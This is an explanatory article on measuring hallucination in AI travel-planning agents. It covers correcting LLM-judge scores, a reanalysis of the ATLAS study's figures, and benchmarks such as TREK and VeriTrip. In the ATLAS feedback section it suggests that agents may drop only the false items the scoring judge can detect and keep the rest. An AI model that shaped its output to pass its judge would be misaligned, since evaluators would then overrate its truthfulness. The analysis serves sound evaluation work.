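### Checking the judge against people

People have to check a random sample of plans to fill in such a table. The evaluator should draw whole plans from every agent and trip length before looking at the judge's verdicts. A sample of only rejected plans would reveal true items that the judge marked false, but none of the plans it passed by mistake.

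The checkers can phone hotels and restaurants, look at museums' official websites, and look up flights in the airlines' own schedules. For a flat on a booking site, they may have to enter the dates or write to the host. They should make all these checks within a day or two of the judge's check, without seeing its verdicts. On the phone, an open question such as "When do you open on Mondays?" is safer than "Do you serve breakfast on Mondays?", which a busy waiter may answer with a quick yes.

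Checking 50 plans by hand, with an average of 23 items each, means checking 1,150 items, which takes about 96 hours at five minutes per item. People also make mistakes, and a 1 percent error rate distorts their plan-level results just as it does the judge's. A second person should therefore recheck every item on which the first checker and the judge disagree. They should also recheck a random sample of the items on which the two agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

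A good agent's plans may contain too few false items to test the judge well. If 99 percent of the 1,150 items are true, only about a dozen are false. The evaluator can add more by taking plans that people have confirmed are accurate and making one item in each false.

| Planted item | What it tests | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| An invented hotel with a name like those of real hotels nearby | Whether the judge accepts a near match | Fail |
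| A real hotel moved to another city | Whether it checks the location | Fail |
| A real flight with its departure changed by two hours | Whether it checks details | Fail |
| A closed restaurant that still has an online listing | Whether it trusts outdated pages | Fail |
| A real guesthouse with almost no web presence, confirmed by phone | Whether it rejects obscure places | Pass |
| A real restaurant with an accent missing from its name | Whether it rejects harmless variants | Pass |

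The planted errors should resemble the agent's own, because an absurd hotel name is easy to reject and would make the judge seem more accurate than it is. The closed restaurants are especially useful because they test the judge against misleading pages that already exist, so nobody has to publish new ones.

Running a second judge from another developer, preferably with a different search service, also helps. People can start with the items on which the judges disagree, but they still need to check some items on which the judges agree, since both may well make the same mistakes.

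### How earlier judges did

In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, an early search-equipped judge, and compared its verdicts with those of crowd workers. The two agreed on 72 percent of about 16,000 facts. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. Even if SAFE and the workers were correct whenever they agreed, SAFE would be right on only about 93 percent of the facts. The newer judge in HalluHard agreed with people on 88 percent of its verdicts about a source's content. Both judges would be too inaccurate for an all-or-nothing score on long plans, although a restaurant's address should be easier to check than most of the claims in these tests.

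In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the researcher Martin Monperrus used a more reliable source of truth, his knowledge of his own life. He asked language models for his biography and marked the mistakes. He then gave five judges a list of all the false claims he had found and had them identify which ones appeared in each biography.

| Judge | Share of the errors it found | Share of its findings that were right |
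|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 25% |

These judges only had to match a text against a list, without searching for anything or deciding what was true, and all but one still raised many false alarms. A travel judge could make similar matching errors even when given the right web page.

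### Correcting the score

Once an evaluator knows how often the judge errs, a formula can correct the no-hallucination rate. Suppose the judge passes clean plans with probability a and unclean plans with probability b. If the true share of clean plans is c, the share that the judge passes will be

q = ac + b(1 − c)

Solving for c gives

c = (q − b) / (a − b)

With a = 0.95, b = 0.30 and an observed rate of q = 0.80, the true rate is 0.50 / 0.65, or about 0.77.

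Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and point out that an imperfect judge overrates poor systems and underrates good ones. In this example, the raw score is too high when fewer than 86 percent of plans are clean and too low when more are. An agent with 60 percent clean plans would score 69 percent and one with 95 percent would score 92 percent, so the 35-point gap between them would shrink to 23 points.

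The correction makes the score less precise, because a and b are also estimates. If the 0.80 comes from 180 plans, and people labelled 50 clean and 50 unclean plans to estimate a and b, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95 percent interval from about 64 to 91 percent. They suggest starting with about ten labelled examples of each kind, then using those results to decide which kind needs more.

The evaluator has to measure a and b on whole plans, because calculating them from item-level error rates would assume that the judge's errors are independent, which they usually aren't. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-transaction agents, has a similar mismatch. It measures how many types of failure the judge catches but applies the result to single turns of conversation, so it presents its corrected figures only as rough illustrations.

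The labelled plans don't need to contain the same share of clean plans as the evaluation. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the share of positive cases among the labelled examples from 30 to 70 percent, and the corrected estimate stayed within about 0.7 points of the truth on average. An evaluator can therefore plant errors to get enough unclean plans, but these must be as hard for the judge to detect as the agent's own errors. If they are easier, b will be too low and the corrected score too high.

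### When the correction fails

The formula divides by a − b, so the corrected rate is unreliable when the judge can barely tell clean plans from unclean ones. *Causal Judge Evaluation* found that a − b averaged 0.41 for judges of general answers, but only 0.05 for judges of code correctness. At 0.05, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes the case where a − b is exactly zero, for which no correction exists.

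The formula also cannot correct the result when the judge passes every plan. In that case a is 1, and the formula returns 100 percent for any b below 1, whether the judge misses a tenth of the unclean plans or nine-tenths. *Catching One in Five* describes a real case in which the judge reported no failures, and concludes that only human checks can bound the true failure rate.

If the formula gives a result below 0 or well above 100 percent, a and b probably came from plans unlike those in the evaluation. A difference in trip length is a likely cause, because a judge that wrongly rejects even a few true items will pass far fewer clean week-long plans than clean weekend plans. Estimating a and b separately for each trip length avoids this problem but requires more labelled plans.

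Comparing agents is even riskier, because a and b can differ between them. Suppose two agents each produce 75 percent clean plans. The first agent's unclean plans each contain one false item, and the second's each contain two. The judge passes 95 percent of clean plans from both agents and misses 30 percent of false items, so b is 0.30 for the first agent and about 0.09 for the second.

| | One false item per unclean plan | Two false items per unclean plan |
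|---|---|---|
| True share of clean plans | 75% | 75% |
| Share that the judge passes | 79% | 74% |
| Corrected with b = 0.30 for both | 75% | 67% |
| Corrected with each agent's own b | 75% | 75% |

The raw scores differ by 5 points even though the agents are equal, and correcting both scores with the first agent's error rates widens the gap to 8. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the general point that the bias in a comparison depends on how the judge's errors differ between the groups, not on its overall accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of labels makes the comparison worse than not correcting at all if judge quality differs enough between the models.

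Li studied 20 pairs of successive versions of real coding agents on 250 software problems, using judges that read each proposed fix and tests that showed whether it worked. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points, although some of the increase was noise from dividing by a small number. In 8 of 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the tests couldn't confirm.

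The judges also accepted more of the failed fixes when more capable agents wrote them. Li's paper is a single-author preprint about code, and no one has independently reviewed the fixes yet. But a similar pattern is plausible in travel planning. A weak agent may invent a hotel that no site mentions, while a stronger one may get only the opening hours of a real restaurant wrong. The second mistake is harder to find, so the judge would overrate the stronger agent.

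Feedback can also change b from one round to the next. In ATLAS's live test, the agents received corrections after each plan, including the objection to Modern Homestay 2. Choi and colleagues don't say whether the same judge produced both the scores and these objections. If so, the agents would have replaced the false items the judge could detect and kept those it couldn't, and the remaining unclean plans would be unusually likely to pass. Using separate judges for feedback and scoring would reduce this effect, as long as they don't miss the same false items.

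Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it evaluates. For two travel agents, people would need to label both agents' plans for the same requests, and do so again whenever either agent changes. Once people have labelled the plans, the judge may add little. In Li's study, with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts to the human labels narrowed the interval around the difference between two versions by only 5 percent.

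## Reading the published figures: the ATLAS experiment

Choi and colleagues published no human labels for their judge's verdicts, so nobody can correct the ATLAS scores for the judge's errors. But nearly all the published percentages convert back into whole numbers of plans, which are enough to test several of the paper's conclusions.

In the live experiment of August 2025, the single agent, ReAct and ATLAS each tried to write a plan for each of the 180 requests in TravelPlanner's validation set. Each system had three attempts per request and received a list of faults in its plan after the first and second. Within each attempt, ATLAS could check its drafts up to three times per search and order up to five further searches.

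The paper doesn't name a model next to the live results. It was almost certainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, because that model appears in the captions for both ATLAS's running times, which include live search, and the single agent's live demonstration. The choice of model matters because, in the sandbox, 44.4 percent of ATLAS's plans met every constraint with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 23.3 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

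| System and round | Delivery rate | No-hallucination rate | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, first plan | 81.11% | 65.00% | 3.89% |
| Single agent, after one round of feedback | 85.56% | 62.22% | 17.22% |
| Single agent, after two rounds | 90.00% | 65.56% | 27.22% |
| ReAct, first plan | 100.00% | 76.22% | 21.11% |
| ReAct, after one round of feedback | 100.00% | 74.44% | 51.67% |
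| ReAct, after two rounds | 99.44% | 76.11% | 58.89% |
| ATLAS, first plan | 100.00% | 76.11% | 26.11% |
| ATLAS, after one round of feedback | 100.00% | 84.44% | 69.44% |
| ATLAS, after two rounds | 100.00% | 92.22% | 83.89% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the work needs several agents, since the single agent meets the constraints far less often and hallucinates more. They also conclude that ATLAS uses feedback to reduce factual errors, while ReAct "cannot learn from feedback to improve its factuality". The abstract of the version they presented at ICLR in 2026 gives the final pass rates for the last round (84, 59 and 27 percent) but no hallucination figures.

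### From percentages back to plans

With 180 requests, each plan counts for about 0.56 percentage points. ATLAS's no-hallucination rates correspond to 137, 152 and 166 clean plans. ReAct's first rate, 76.22 percent, doesn't match a whole number of plans, since 137 would give 76.11 percent and 138 would give 76.67. An average over five runs could give 76.22, but that seems unlikely because the final pass rate in the same row is exactly 38 plans out of 180, and ReAct's other first-round pass rates for whole plans are also exact fractions of 180. The figure is most likely an error for 76.11, which would make ReAct's first rate equal to ATLAS's.

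The same arithmetic shows that the study calculated the single agent's rates as shares of all 180 requests, not of delivered plans. In the first round, the single agent delivered 146 plans. If 94 of them were clean, the rate would be 64.38 percent, and if 95 were, it would be 65.07, so the published 65.00 percent cannot be a share of delivered plans. It is exactly 117 of the 180 requests. The single agent's rates in the other two rounds also fit 180 requests but not the number of delivered plans. The same is true of its final pass rates, although the paper defines the final pass rate as a share of delivered plans.

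The appendix's wording suggests that an undelivered plan counts as a failure. If so, all of the single agent's clean plans are among those it delivered, and its score on delivered plans alone is much higher than its overall score.

| | First plan | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent: plans delivered | 146 | 154 | 162 |
| Single agent: clean plans | 117 | 112 | 118 |
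| Single agent: clean share of delivered plans | 80.1% | 72.7% | 72.8% |
| ReAct: clean share of delivered plans | 76.1% | 74.4% | 76.5% |
| ATLAS: clean share of delivered plans | 76.1% | 84.4% | 92.2% |

By this measure, the single agent does better than both other systems in the first round, but after feedback it does slightly worse than ReAct and much worse than ATLAS. The claim that it hallucinates more in the first round therefore depends on counting missing plans as hallucinations. That is a reasonable way to score a travel service, but it doesn't show that the first-round plans users receive are less truthful.

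The 80.1 percent may overstate how well the single agent did, though. It failed to deliver a plan for 34 requests, and if those were the hardest ones, it had an easier set than ReAct and ATLAS did. A comparison limited to the 146 requests for which all three systems returned a plan would remove this advantage, but the paper doesn't include one. Feedback also did little to make the single agent more truthful. It delivered 16 more plans in the last round than in the first, but only one more clean plan.

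If the evaluation script passed empty plans because they contain no false details, the 117 clean plans would include the 34 missing ones, leaving 83 clean plans among the 146 delivered, or 57 percent. This is unlikely, because the appendix's formula counts plans whose details all come from sound search results, and an empty plan meets that condition only on a very literal reading. Publishing the number of clean delivered plans would have ruled it out.

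According to Choi and colleagues' failure analysis, the agent consistently answered from memory instead of searching, which makes even 65 percent surprisingly high. The main text's definition requires every detail to come from the search results, so a plan written from memory should fail however accurate it is. Unless the agent searched more often than the analysis implies, the judge probably checked only whether each detail exists on the web, as the appendix describes. In that case, the published scores measure factual accuracy and are weak evidence of faithfulness to the search results.

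### ATLAS and ReAct start level

Assuming that ReAct's 76.22 percent is an error, ATLAS and ReAct each produced 137 plans without hallucinations in the first round. ATLAS's entire lead in truthfulness therefore appeared after feedback, even though its extra steps for checking plans and requesting new searches had already run in the first round.

This is odd because the same system greatly reduced the number of sandbox plans with hallucinated details. One possible reason is that the checking agent can't detect false records, which the live search agent can write but a sandbox database doesn't return. If most of the false details in the live test came from such records, checking the plans would have made little difference.

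It's also possible that the checking agent removed some invented details but the additional searches brought in new ones. The paper doesn't count false details at each stage, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Equal results in one test also don't prove that the two systems are equally truthful, because with 180 plans each, chance alone could hide a difference of up to about nine points in either direction.

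### What the feedback gives away

The California trip is the paper's only complete example of live feedback. ATLAS's second prompt contained the original request, the entire first plan and four complaints:

- The plan used the restaurant Sweet Maple twice.
- It combined flights with driving between cities.
- Breakfast at Humble Bird was "invalid in the sandbox".
- "The accommodation information in day 1 is hallucinated."

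The next plan included neither Humble Bird nor the day 1 hotel, Modern Homestay 2. The later scores therefore measure, at least in part, how well a system removes items after being told they are false. That skill is useful, but it is different from avoiding false items in the first place.

The final pass rate has the same problem. TravelPlanner penalises any plan that repeats a restaurant or combines flights with driving, although a real traveller may be happy with both. ATLAS wasn't given these two rules at the start. For the California trip, the first list of constraints it generated required a flight from Hawaii and driving within California, so a violation was inevitable. The feedback then stated the rule. When Choi and colleagues supplied the same two rules in advance in the sandbox, ATLAS's final pass rate rose from 44.4 to 59.4 percent, without any feedback on particular plans. Some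 of the live improvement, from 26.1 to 83.9 percent, presumably also came from learning how the benchmark scores plans.

In another of the study's experiments, run in the sandbox, later turns added requirements, such as a budget or a cuisine, instead of correcting faults. ATLAS's final pass rate was about 39 percent when one requirement arrived late and 32 to 34 percent when two did. It still beat ReAct, which passed 26 to 30 percent and 15 to 17 percent, respectively. But there was no rise comparable to the live test's climb to 84 percent, so having several turns doesn't by itself make plans better. The sandbox also offers fewer options, which accounts for some of the difference.

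The best defense of ATLAS is that ReAct received feedback too. If being told about false items were enough, ReAct should also have produced more plans without hallucinations, but it had 137 at the start, 134 after one round and 137 after two. ReAct could use other kinds of feedback, because the number of its plans that met every constraint rose from 38 to 106. Something about ATLAS's design must therefore have helped it deal with false details in particular.

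That doesn't necessarily mean ATLAS became better at finding true items. Suppose three-, five- and seven-day plans contain 14, 23 and 32 items, and errors are independent. A score of 76 percent then means about one item in 83 is false. In the California example, ATLAS's second plan kept most of the first and brought in six new items. If feedback identified every false item, and each revision replaced them and brought in six new items as accurate as before, about 93 percent of the revised plans would contain no false items. This is close to ATLAS's final score, even though the calculation assumes no improvement in the accuracy of new items.

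Suppose a system writes an entirely new plan after each round of feedback. It would avoid the items already flagged but make new errors at the same rate, so its score would stay near 76 percent, as ReAct's did. The difference between ATLAS and ReAct could therefore come from how much of its previous plan each system keeps. ATLAS reuses its records between rounds, but the paper doesn't specify whether ReAct does.

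This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't fit the figures perfectly. It predicts that ATLAS would reach 93 percent after one round, but it reached 84. The feedback may have missed some false items, or ATLAS may have replaced some false items with other false ones. The paper includes none of ReAct's successive plans, so a reader can't check how much ReAct rewrote.

An evaluator could settle the question by scoring the new items in each revision separately. If their accuracy rises from round to round, the system is learning to avoid false details. If only the share of clean plans rises, the system is mainly removing the false details that the feedback identified. The evaluator could also withhold feedback about hallucinations for a random half of the requests, while still sending feedback about budgets and repeated restaurants. The difference between the two halves would show how much the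 hallucination feedback contributes.

It would also help to compare ATLAS with a simple script that replaces each flagged hotel or restaurant with the next one from the same list of records. ATLAS should do better than the script if its constraints and checks contribute anything beyond acting on the complaint. The script would need almost no computation, whereas ATLAS's median running time in the sandbox was two to three times ReAct's, and it produced nine to fourteen times as much output text.

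Choi and colleagues intend the feedback to imitate a user who revises a plan together with the system. A user can easily see that a restaurant appears twice, but would have to search for Modern Homestay 2 to find out that it doesn't exist, and a traveller who trusts the plan may not search until it is time to book. The first-round score of 76 percent is therefore the better guide to how ATLAS performs for an ordinary user. The 92 percent is more relevant to a service whose own judge checks each plan and returns it for correction before the user sees it.

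### How much could be chance

A test with 180 requests leaves some uncertainty even if the judge makes no mistakes. These are approximate 95 percent intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, which works better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when a share is near 100 percent.

| | Clean plans out of 180 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, first plan | 117 | 65.0% | 58–72% |
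| ReAct, after two rounds | 137 | 76.1% | 69–82% |
| ATLAS, first plan | 137 | 76.1% | 69–82% |
| ATLAS, after one round | 152 | 84.4% | 78–89% |
| ATLAS, after two rounds | 166 | 92.2% | 87–95% |

In the last round, ATLAS leads ReAct by 16 points, and their intervals do not overlap. The interval for the gap is about 9 to 23 points if the two sets of plans are treated as independent, so chance is a poor explanation for the lead.

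Both systems answered the same 180 requests, so their results are related. For example, a week in three small towns may be harder for both to plan than a weekend in Chicago. A *paired comparison* takes this into account by counting only the requests on which one system produced a clean plan and the other didn't. Requests on which both succeeded or both failed don't help decide which system is better.

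The paper doesn't include results for individual requests, but the totals limit what those results could have been. In the last round, 14 of ATLAS's plans were unclean, so ReAct could have beaten ATLAS on at most 14 requests. To reach its total, ATLAS must have beaten ReAct on 29 more requests than it lost.

| | ATLAS clean, ReAct not | ReAct clean, ATLAS not | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
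| Most overlap between their failures | 29 | 0 | 11–22 points |
| Least overlap | 43 | 14 | 8–24 points |

ATLAS's lead holds even under the least favourable pairing. If the two systems mostly failed on the same requests, the paired interval would be much narrower than the unpaired one, without judging any more plans. Anyone publishing a comparison like this should release a table with one row per request and one column per system and round, which takes very little space.

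Pairing would be even more useful for the first round, where the totals are equal. The two systems may have failed on the same 43 requests, which would suggest that the search results or the judge caused most of the failures. Or they may have failed on completely different ones, in which case each has weaknesses that the totals don't show.

The totals also show the range of plans that could have been both clean and within the constraints. In the last round, ATLAS had 166 clean plans and 151 that met every constraint, so between 137 and 151 met both conditions. For ReAct, the range is 63 to 106. ATLAS's minimum is above ReAct's maximum, so ATLAS leads on this combined measure, provided that the judge treated both systems alike.

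These intervals all assume that plans succeed or fail independently. A fault that affects many plans at once, such as a booking site that blocks the judge for a day, can move the score much further than the intervals suggest. Running the whole experiment several times would help detect such faults, but Choi and colleagues report no repeated live runs.

The paper's sandbox results hint at how much scores might vary between repeated runs. ReAct's final pass rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 180 requests is 20.6 percent in the main results, 17.8 percent in a breakdown of ATLAS's components, and 22.8 percent when averaged from its published rates for the three trip lengths. The paper doesn't explain the differences, which may come from separate runs, slightly different settings or mistakes in the tables. If they come from separate runs, a system's score can move by five points even when the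 database stays the same. That variation would be too small to account for a 16-point lead, but a difference of a few points between two systems would be very weak evidence that one is better.

A comparison based on a much larger sample can still be misleading. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that two deep research agents together made up 10.7 percent of the web addresses they cited (interval 10.2 to 11.2), compared with 4.8 percent for eight ordinary models with search. The deep research figure mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which cited 113 addresses per query and made up 13.3 percent of them. OpenAI's agent cited 41 per query and made up 3.5 percent, less than the average for the ordinary models. The narrow interval also appears to have been calculated as if every address were independent, although one faulty answer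 can contain dozens of made-up addresses.

ATLAS's scores weight every request equally, but they combine trips of three, five and seven days, which can differ greatly in difficulty. In the sandbox, ATLAS's final pass rate was 75.0 percent for three-day trips, 31.7 percent for five-day trips and 26.7 percent for seven-day trips. The live no-hallucination rate has no such breakdown, so an evaluator whose users mostly take week-long trips can't tell whether to expect 92 percent or something much lower.

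### What the paper leaves out

The September 2025 version of the paper omits the judge's prompt and accuracy, confidence intervals for the live scores, and a count of items the judge couldn't settle. It also doesn't identify who or what wrote the feedback. If the scoring judge wrote it, part of the rise to 92 percent may come from ATLAS learning to avoid real places the judge couldn't find.

The high final score also makes it unlikely that the judge was very strict. With the item counts used above, 92 percent of plans can pass only if the judge rejects no more than about one item in 280, counting both real errors and its own mistakes. HalluHard's judge disagreed with people on about 12 percent of its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim. Looking up a restaurant is easier than checking a legal or scientific claim, but probably not easy enough to explain so large a difference. A judge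 that only had to confirm that each place exists, or one that accepted items too readily, could more plausibly reject so few items. The rejection rate could also be higher if errors cluster in a few plans, so the calculation can't establish which kind of judge this was.

There seems to be no published replication of the live experiment or comparable live-search test with models from 2026. The newer benchmarks closest to it use fixed data. *Trip+* (2026) tests travel agents over several turns in a fixed sandbox, and requirements from earlier turns stay in force unless the user removes them. The benchmark records the requirements a correct response must meet at each turn, but the agent cannot see this record. Later turns therefore test whether an agent remembers and adapts to what the user wants, without showing it the evaluator's verdicts.

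Qi and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 against their synthetic database, and its plans were free of hallucination on 94.9 percent of tasks. This figure isn't comparable with ATLAS's best live score, which is slightly lower, because they checked plans against a complete database, whereas ATLAS's plans came from the open web and had already been through two rounds of correction. GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible plan on only 46.2 percent of the 533 tasks that had a solution, mostly because it didn't meet all of the traveller's stated and unstated needs. The two rates were much closer in ATLAS's last live round, at 92 and 84 percent, but ATLAS's feedback had pointed out constraint violations as well as false details.

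## When a fixed collection or a rule-based check serves better

Even if the ATLAS paper had included the judge's verdicts and the pages behind them, nobody could repeat the experiment exactly. *LongSearchEval* (2026) explains, for a test of long web searches, that recalculating the score from saved verdicts gives the same result, but rerunning the judge may not, because the company that hosts the model may have changed it.

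The search service can change too. The agents in *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) search through Tavily, a commercial service that doesn't disclose its index or its ranking method. The paper advises treating a score as an average over the service's possible states, and checking why a run failed before blaming the model, because the search results may have been worse that day.

Some failures have little to do with the agent. *ScholarGym* (2026) cites earlier work in which failed evaluations often resulted from timeouts and from sites that block automated visitors. *TimeWarp* (2026) expects more sites to block automated visitors in future. It also says that nobody has yet measured the accuracy of judges for live websites across several realistic benchmarks.

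The cost of live judging also grows with the number of items. A hundred week-long plans contain about 3,200 items, and a judge that can search up to five times per item, like HalluHard's, may need 16,000 searches. Looking up the same items in a database costs almost nothing. When the agent changes, it writes new plans with different hotels, so many of the live searches have to be repeated.

A model judge is also harder to audit than a script. A reader can check the passage the judge quotes but can't see why the judge accepted a hotel with a slightly different name. With a script, the reader can look at the matching rule.

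### Fixed rules in an invented world

Qi and colleagues' benchmark, *TREK*, does not use a language-model judge. A traveller can carry out a plan from start to finish only if all its parts work together, and Qi and colleagues argue that no judge's score can certify this because judges are too biased and unstable.

Scripts generated the benchmark's database of 212,530 records for 375 cities, made up of 107,195 flights, 55,814 attractions, 39,396 hotels and 10,125 rental cars. The airports are real, but everything a traveller could book is invented. Agents get up to 15 searches, using tools modelled on those of real travel services. They submit each plan in a fixed format, so no language model has to extract the items before they are checked. TravelPlanner's sandbox check uses GPT-4-Turbo for that step.

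| Dimension | What the rules check |
|---|---|
| Requested elements | The plan includes every hotel, attraction or type of car that the user named, and lodging for every night away |
| Unstated needs | The bookings have facilities that suit the type of traveller, such as ramps |
| Single-city coverage | The plan books the right city |
| Multi-city coverage | The plan books every required city |
| Budget | The total at the database's prices is within the limit |
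| Truth | Every flight, hotel, attraction and car matches a record |
| Opening hours | Each visit fits the opening hours and is long enough |
| Travel time | The traveller can get from one event to the next in time |
| Impossible requests | The agent refuses and names the right cause |

For two places d kilometres apart, the minimum travel time in minutes is

min(max(45, 15 + d), 180 + 60d/700)

The travel-time check uses the shorter of two estimates. The first assumes ground travel at 60 kilometres an hour plus 15 minutes, with a minimum of 45 minutes. The second assumes a flight at 700 kilometres an hour plus three hours at airports. For two places 700 kilometres apart, the estimates are 715 minutes by road and 240 by air, so a plan must leave at least four hours between them. Agents can run this calculation as often as they like without using up a search. Qwen3-Next-80B ran it on 95.6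 percent of the tasks but still failed the travel-time check on 93.8 percent of the tasks where the check applied.

The truth check is all-or-nothing, like the no-hallucination rate. It covers names, cities and flight schedules but not prices, because an agent may reasonably round a price. An invented low price still can't help a plan pass the budget check, since the script calculates the total from the database. This avoids a weakness in the ATLAS experiment, where the search agent's own records may have supplied the prices.

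Each solvable task comes with a reference itinerary that earns full marks, and each impossible task with a correct refusal, so low scores on the benchmark can't be due to rules that no answer could satisfy. Ten PhD researchers and five people from the travel industry rated the itineraries for realism and for whether a traveller could follow them, giving an average of 4.25 out of 5. The researchers revised plans that scored low or divided the raters. But nobody rated the agents' plans, so it is unknown how closely the benchmark scores match people's opinions of them.

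These are the results for five of the 15 models.

| Model | Truthful | Executable | All needs met | Fully feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 50.7% | 46.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 92.9% | 44.8% | 32.8% | 17.1% |
| Grok-4.3 | 76.2% | 15.8% | 23.1% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.6% | 14.1% | 30.2% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 60.0% | 3.9% | 6.9% | 0.4% |

"Executable" here covers opening hours and travel times. The last column includes only the 533 solvable tasks. The median model produced a fully feasible plan for 6.6 percent of those tasks, and the worst model produced none. Each model ran only once, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers couldn't test any Claude model from their location.

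DeepSeek-V3.2 was as truthful as GPT-5.6 but produced about a ninth as many feasible plans, so a truth score is a poor guide to whether anyone could follow a plan. Qi and colleagues are right to distinguish the two. Choi and colleagues use the no-hallucination rate only to measure whether a plan's details are true, and they report separately whether the plan meets the constraints. For example, a plan might schedule a museum in San Francisco at ten and lunch in San Diego at noon. If both places are real and open, the plan contains no hallucinations, but it is useless, and the constraint check should reject it.

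The complaint that judged scores are hard to repeat and audit does apply to the no-hallucination rate.

*TREK* can check a plan only against its own records. Its instructions state that every record is real and correct, and forbid agents to refuse a task because the data looks wrong. That is fair in a sandbox, but it means the test can't distinguish an agent that notices an outdated listing from one that accepts everything it reads.

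Its fixed rules hold every plan to the same standard, but choosing that standard also takes judgement. The researchers capped the required minimum visit at 60 minutes because enforcing the full minimum durations in the database would have failed 26 percent of the timed visits in their own reference plans.

A sandbox can use real data instead. *TravelEval* has 19,584 places of interest in ten cities and simulates the whole trip, including queues, so a long wait in the morning can make an afternoon visit impossible. But like TravelPlanner's check, it rejects real places that are missing from its data.

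### Real pages that no longer change

*VeriTrip* takes a middle course. It uses a frozen collection of 8,210 documents and 4,146 images about 15 cities in China and the United States. The documents come from booking sites, official pages and travellers' posts, and the researchers deliberately kept outdated opinions and contradictory reviews. Agents search this material much as they would search the web. For restaurants, they get structured records instead, because few pages gave complete details. The 228 requests use photos in place of some place names, so the agent may first have to work out where a cropped picture was taken.

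To check the plans, the researchers made a second database that the agents can't see. A language model extracted flight times, hotel names, opening hours and other facts from the collected material, and people compared every entry with the originals. A script then splits each plan into single facts and looks them up. Numbers and times have to match exactly, while names only have to be similar enough. The plan's *factual reliability* is the share of facts that match, not counting restaurants.

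| Model | Factual reliability, simple requests | Factual reliability, complex requests | Delivery rate, complex requests | Tool calls, complex requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.8% | 68.6% | 77.0% | 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.8% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 8 |
| o3 | 46.8% | 53.4% | 65.6% | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 48.2% | 51.4% | 69.6% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.8% | 44.9% | 69.5% | 14 |

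All eleven models got more facts right on complex requests than on simple ones. *VeriTrip* suggests that complex requests made them search more and rely less on memory. That may be part of the reason, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with about a fifth as many tool calls, so how a model reads the pages must matter too.

These percentages are far below ATLAS's 92, but they are shares of facts rather than of plans, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Even the best model would score far lower if a plan counted only when all its facts were right. If 68.6 percent of facts are right and errors are independent, only about one in 200 plans with 14 facts would have no errors.

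The hidden database contains what the pages claim, so an agent that copies a wrong departure time from a page still passes the check. A match also doesn't prove that the agent read the page, since it may have remembered the fact.

Agents have to cite their evidence documents for attractions, and these citations could show whether the attractions are real. In one published plan, though, GPT-4o-mini cited its documents as 1, 2 and 3 instead of using the real identifiers the search tool had returned. The attractions may well have been real, but nobody could have used those citations to check. *VeriTrip* calls this numbering lazy, but the prompt may also have contributed, because its sample citation is just the number 20.

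A script can catch citations to documents the agent never retrieved by comparing the cited identifiers with the ones the tool returned during the same run. Checking only that a cited document exists isn't enough, because a made-up identifier such as 1 may match a real document in the collection. Someone still has to compare the document's text with the claim, since a model can attach a correct identifier to the wrong fact.

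Another failure would be easy to miss without a stored page. Qwen-VL-Max searched for a high-speed train, found one for a different date and put it in the plan without searching again. The train was real, so a judge that checked only its number would have passed it. The script marked all the train's details as wrong.

Readers can also find faults in a rule-based checker by comparing its code with its stated constraints, while a similar inconsistency in a judge might go unnoticed for months. The sample code for *VeriTrip*'s budget rule accepts a total 50 percent over the traveller's limit, but the list of constraints allows only 10 percent. One of these figures is presumably a mistake.

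### New questions with known answers

An evaluator can also keep live web search but ask only questions with known answers. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) does this with recent news. The researchers take events from Wikipedia's news archive, collect about five articles on each, and have GPT-5.1 write a question that requires more than one of the articles, along with its answer. The model then answers the question again from the articles, and the researchers keep the question only if the two answers agree. For the main test set, a person also reviewed the questions that had passed the automatic checks and rejected about 15 percent, leaving 200.

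Regular renewal keeps the answers out of the models' training data. The first release had more than 1,000 questions, including a training set, and cost about $700. The researchers have committed to quarterly updates. Models answered between 3.5 and 21.5 percent of the test questions correctly without internet access, and between 11 and 90 percent with search. By contrast, GPT-5.2 could answer 72.2 percent of FreshQA, an older set of questions on changing facts, without searching.

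Models got a few answers right without search by guessing well. For example, several inferred that the CIA was the US agency that had struck a dock in Venezuela. An evaluator should therefore run the same questions with search off and compare the two scores.

Comparing an agent's answers to a fixed answer key works for facts with one short, lasting answer. Zhang and colleagues exclude questions whose answers may change, which would rule out questions about most fares and all room availability. A week in California can also be planned in many acceptable ways, so nobody can write down a single correct plan in advance. Single questions also don't test how an agent puts a plan together.

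A set of short factual questions could be a useful test of a travel planner's search agent. An evaluator might ask which museum closed for repairs last month, or when a ferry leaves on a stated date under a new timetable. If the agent answers correctly but the travel plans contain wrong ferry times, the fault probably lies in a step after the search.

### The reply for live judging

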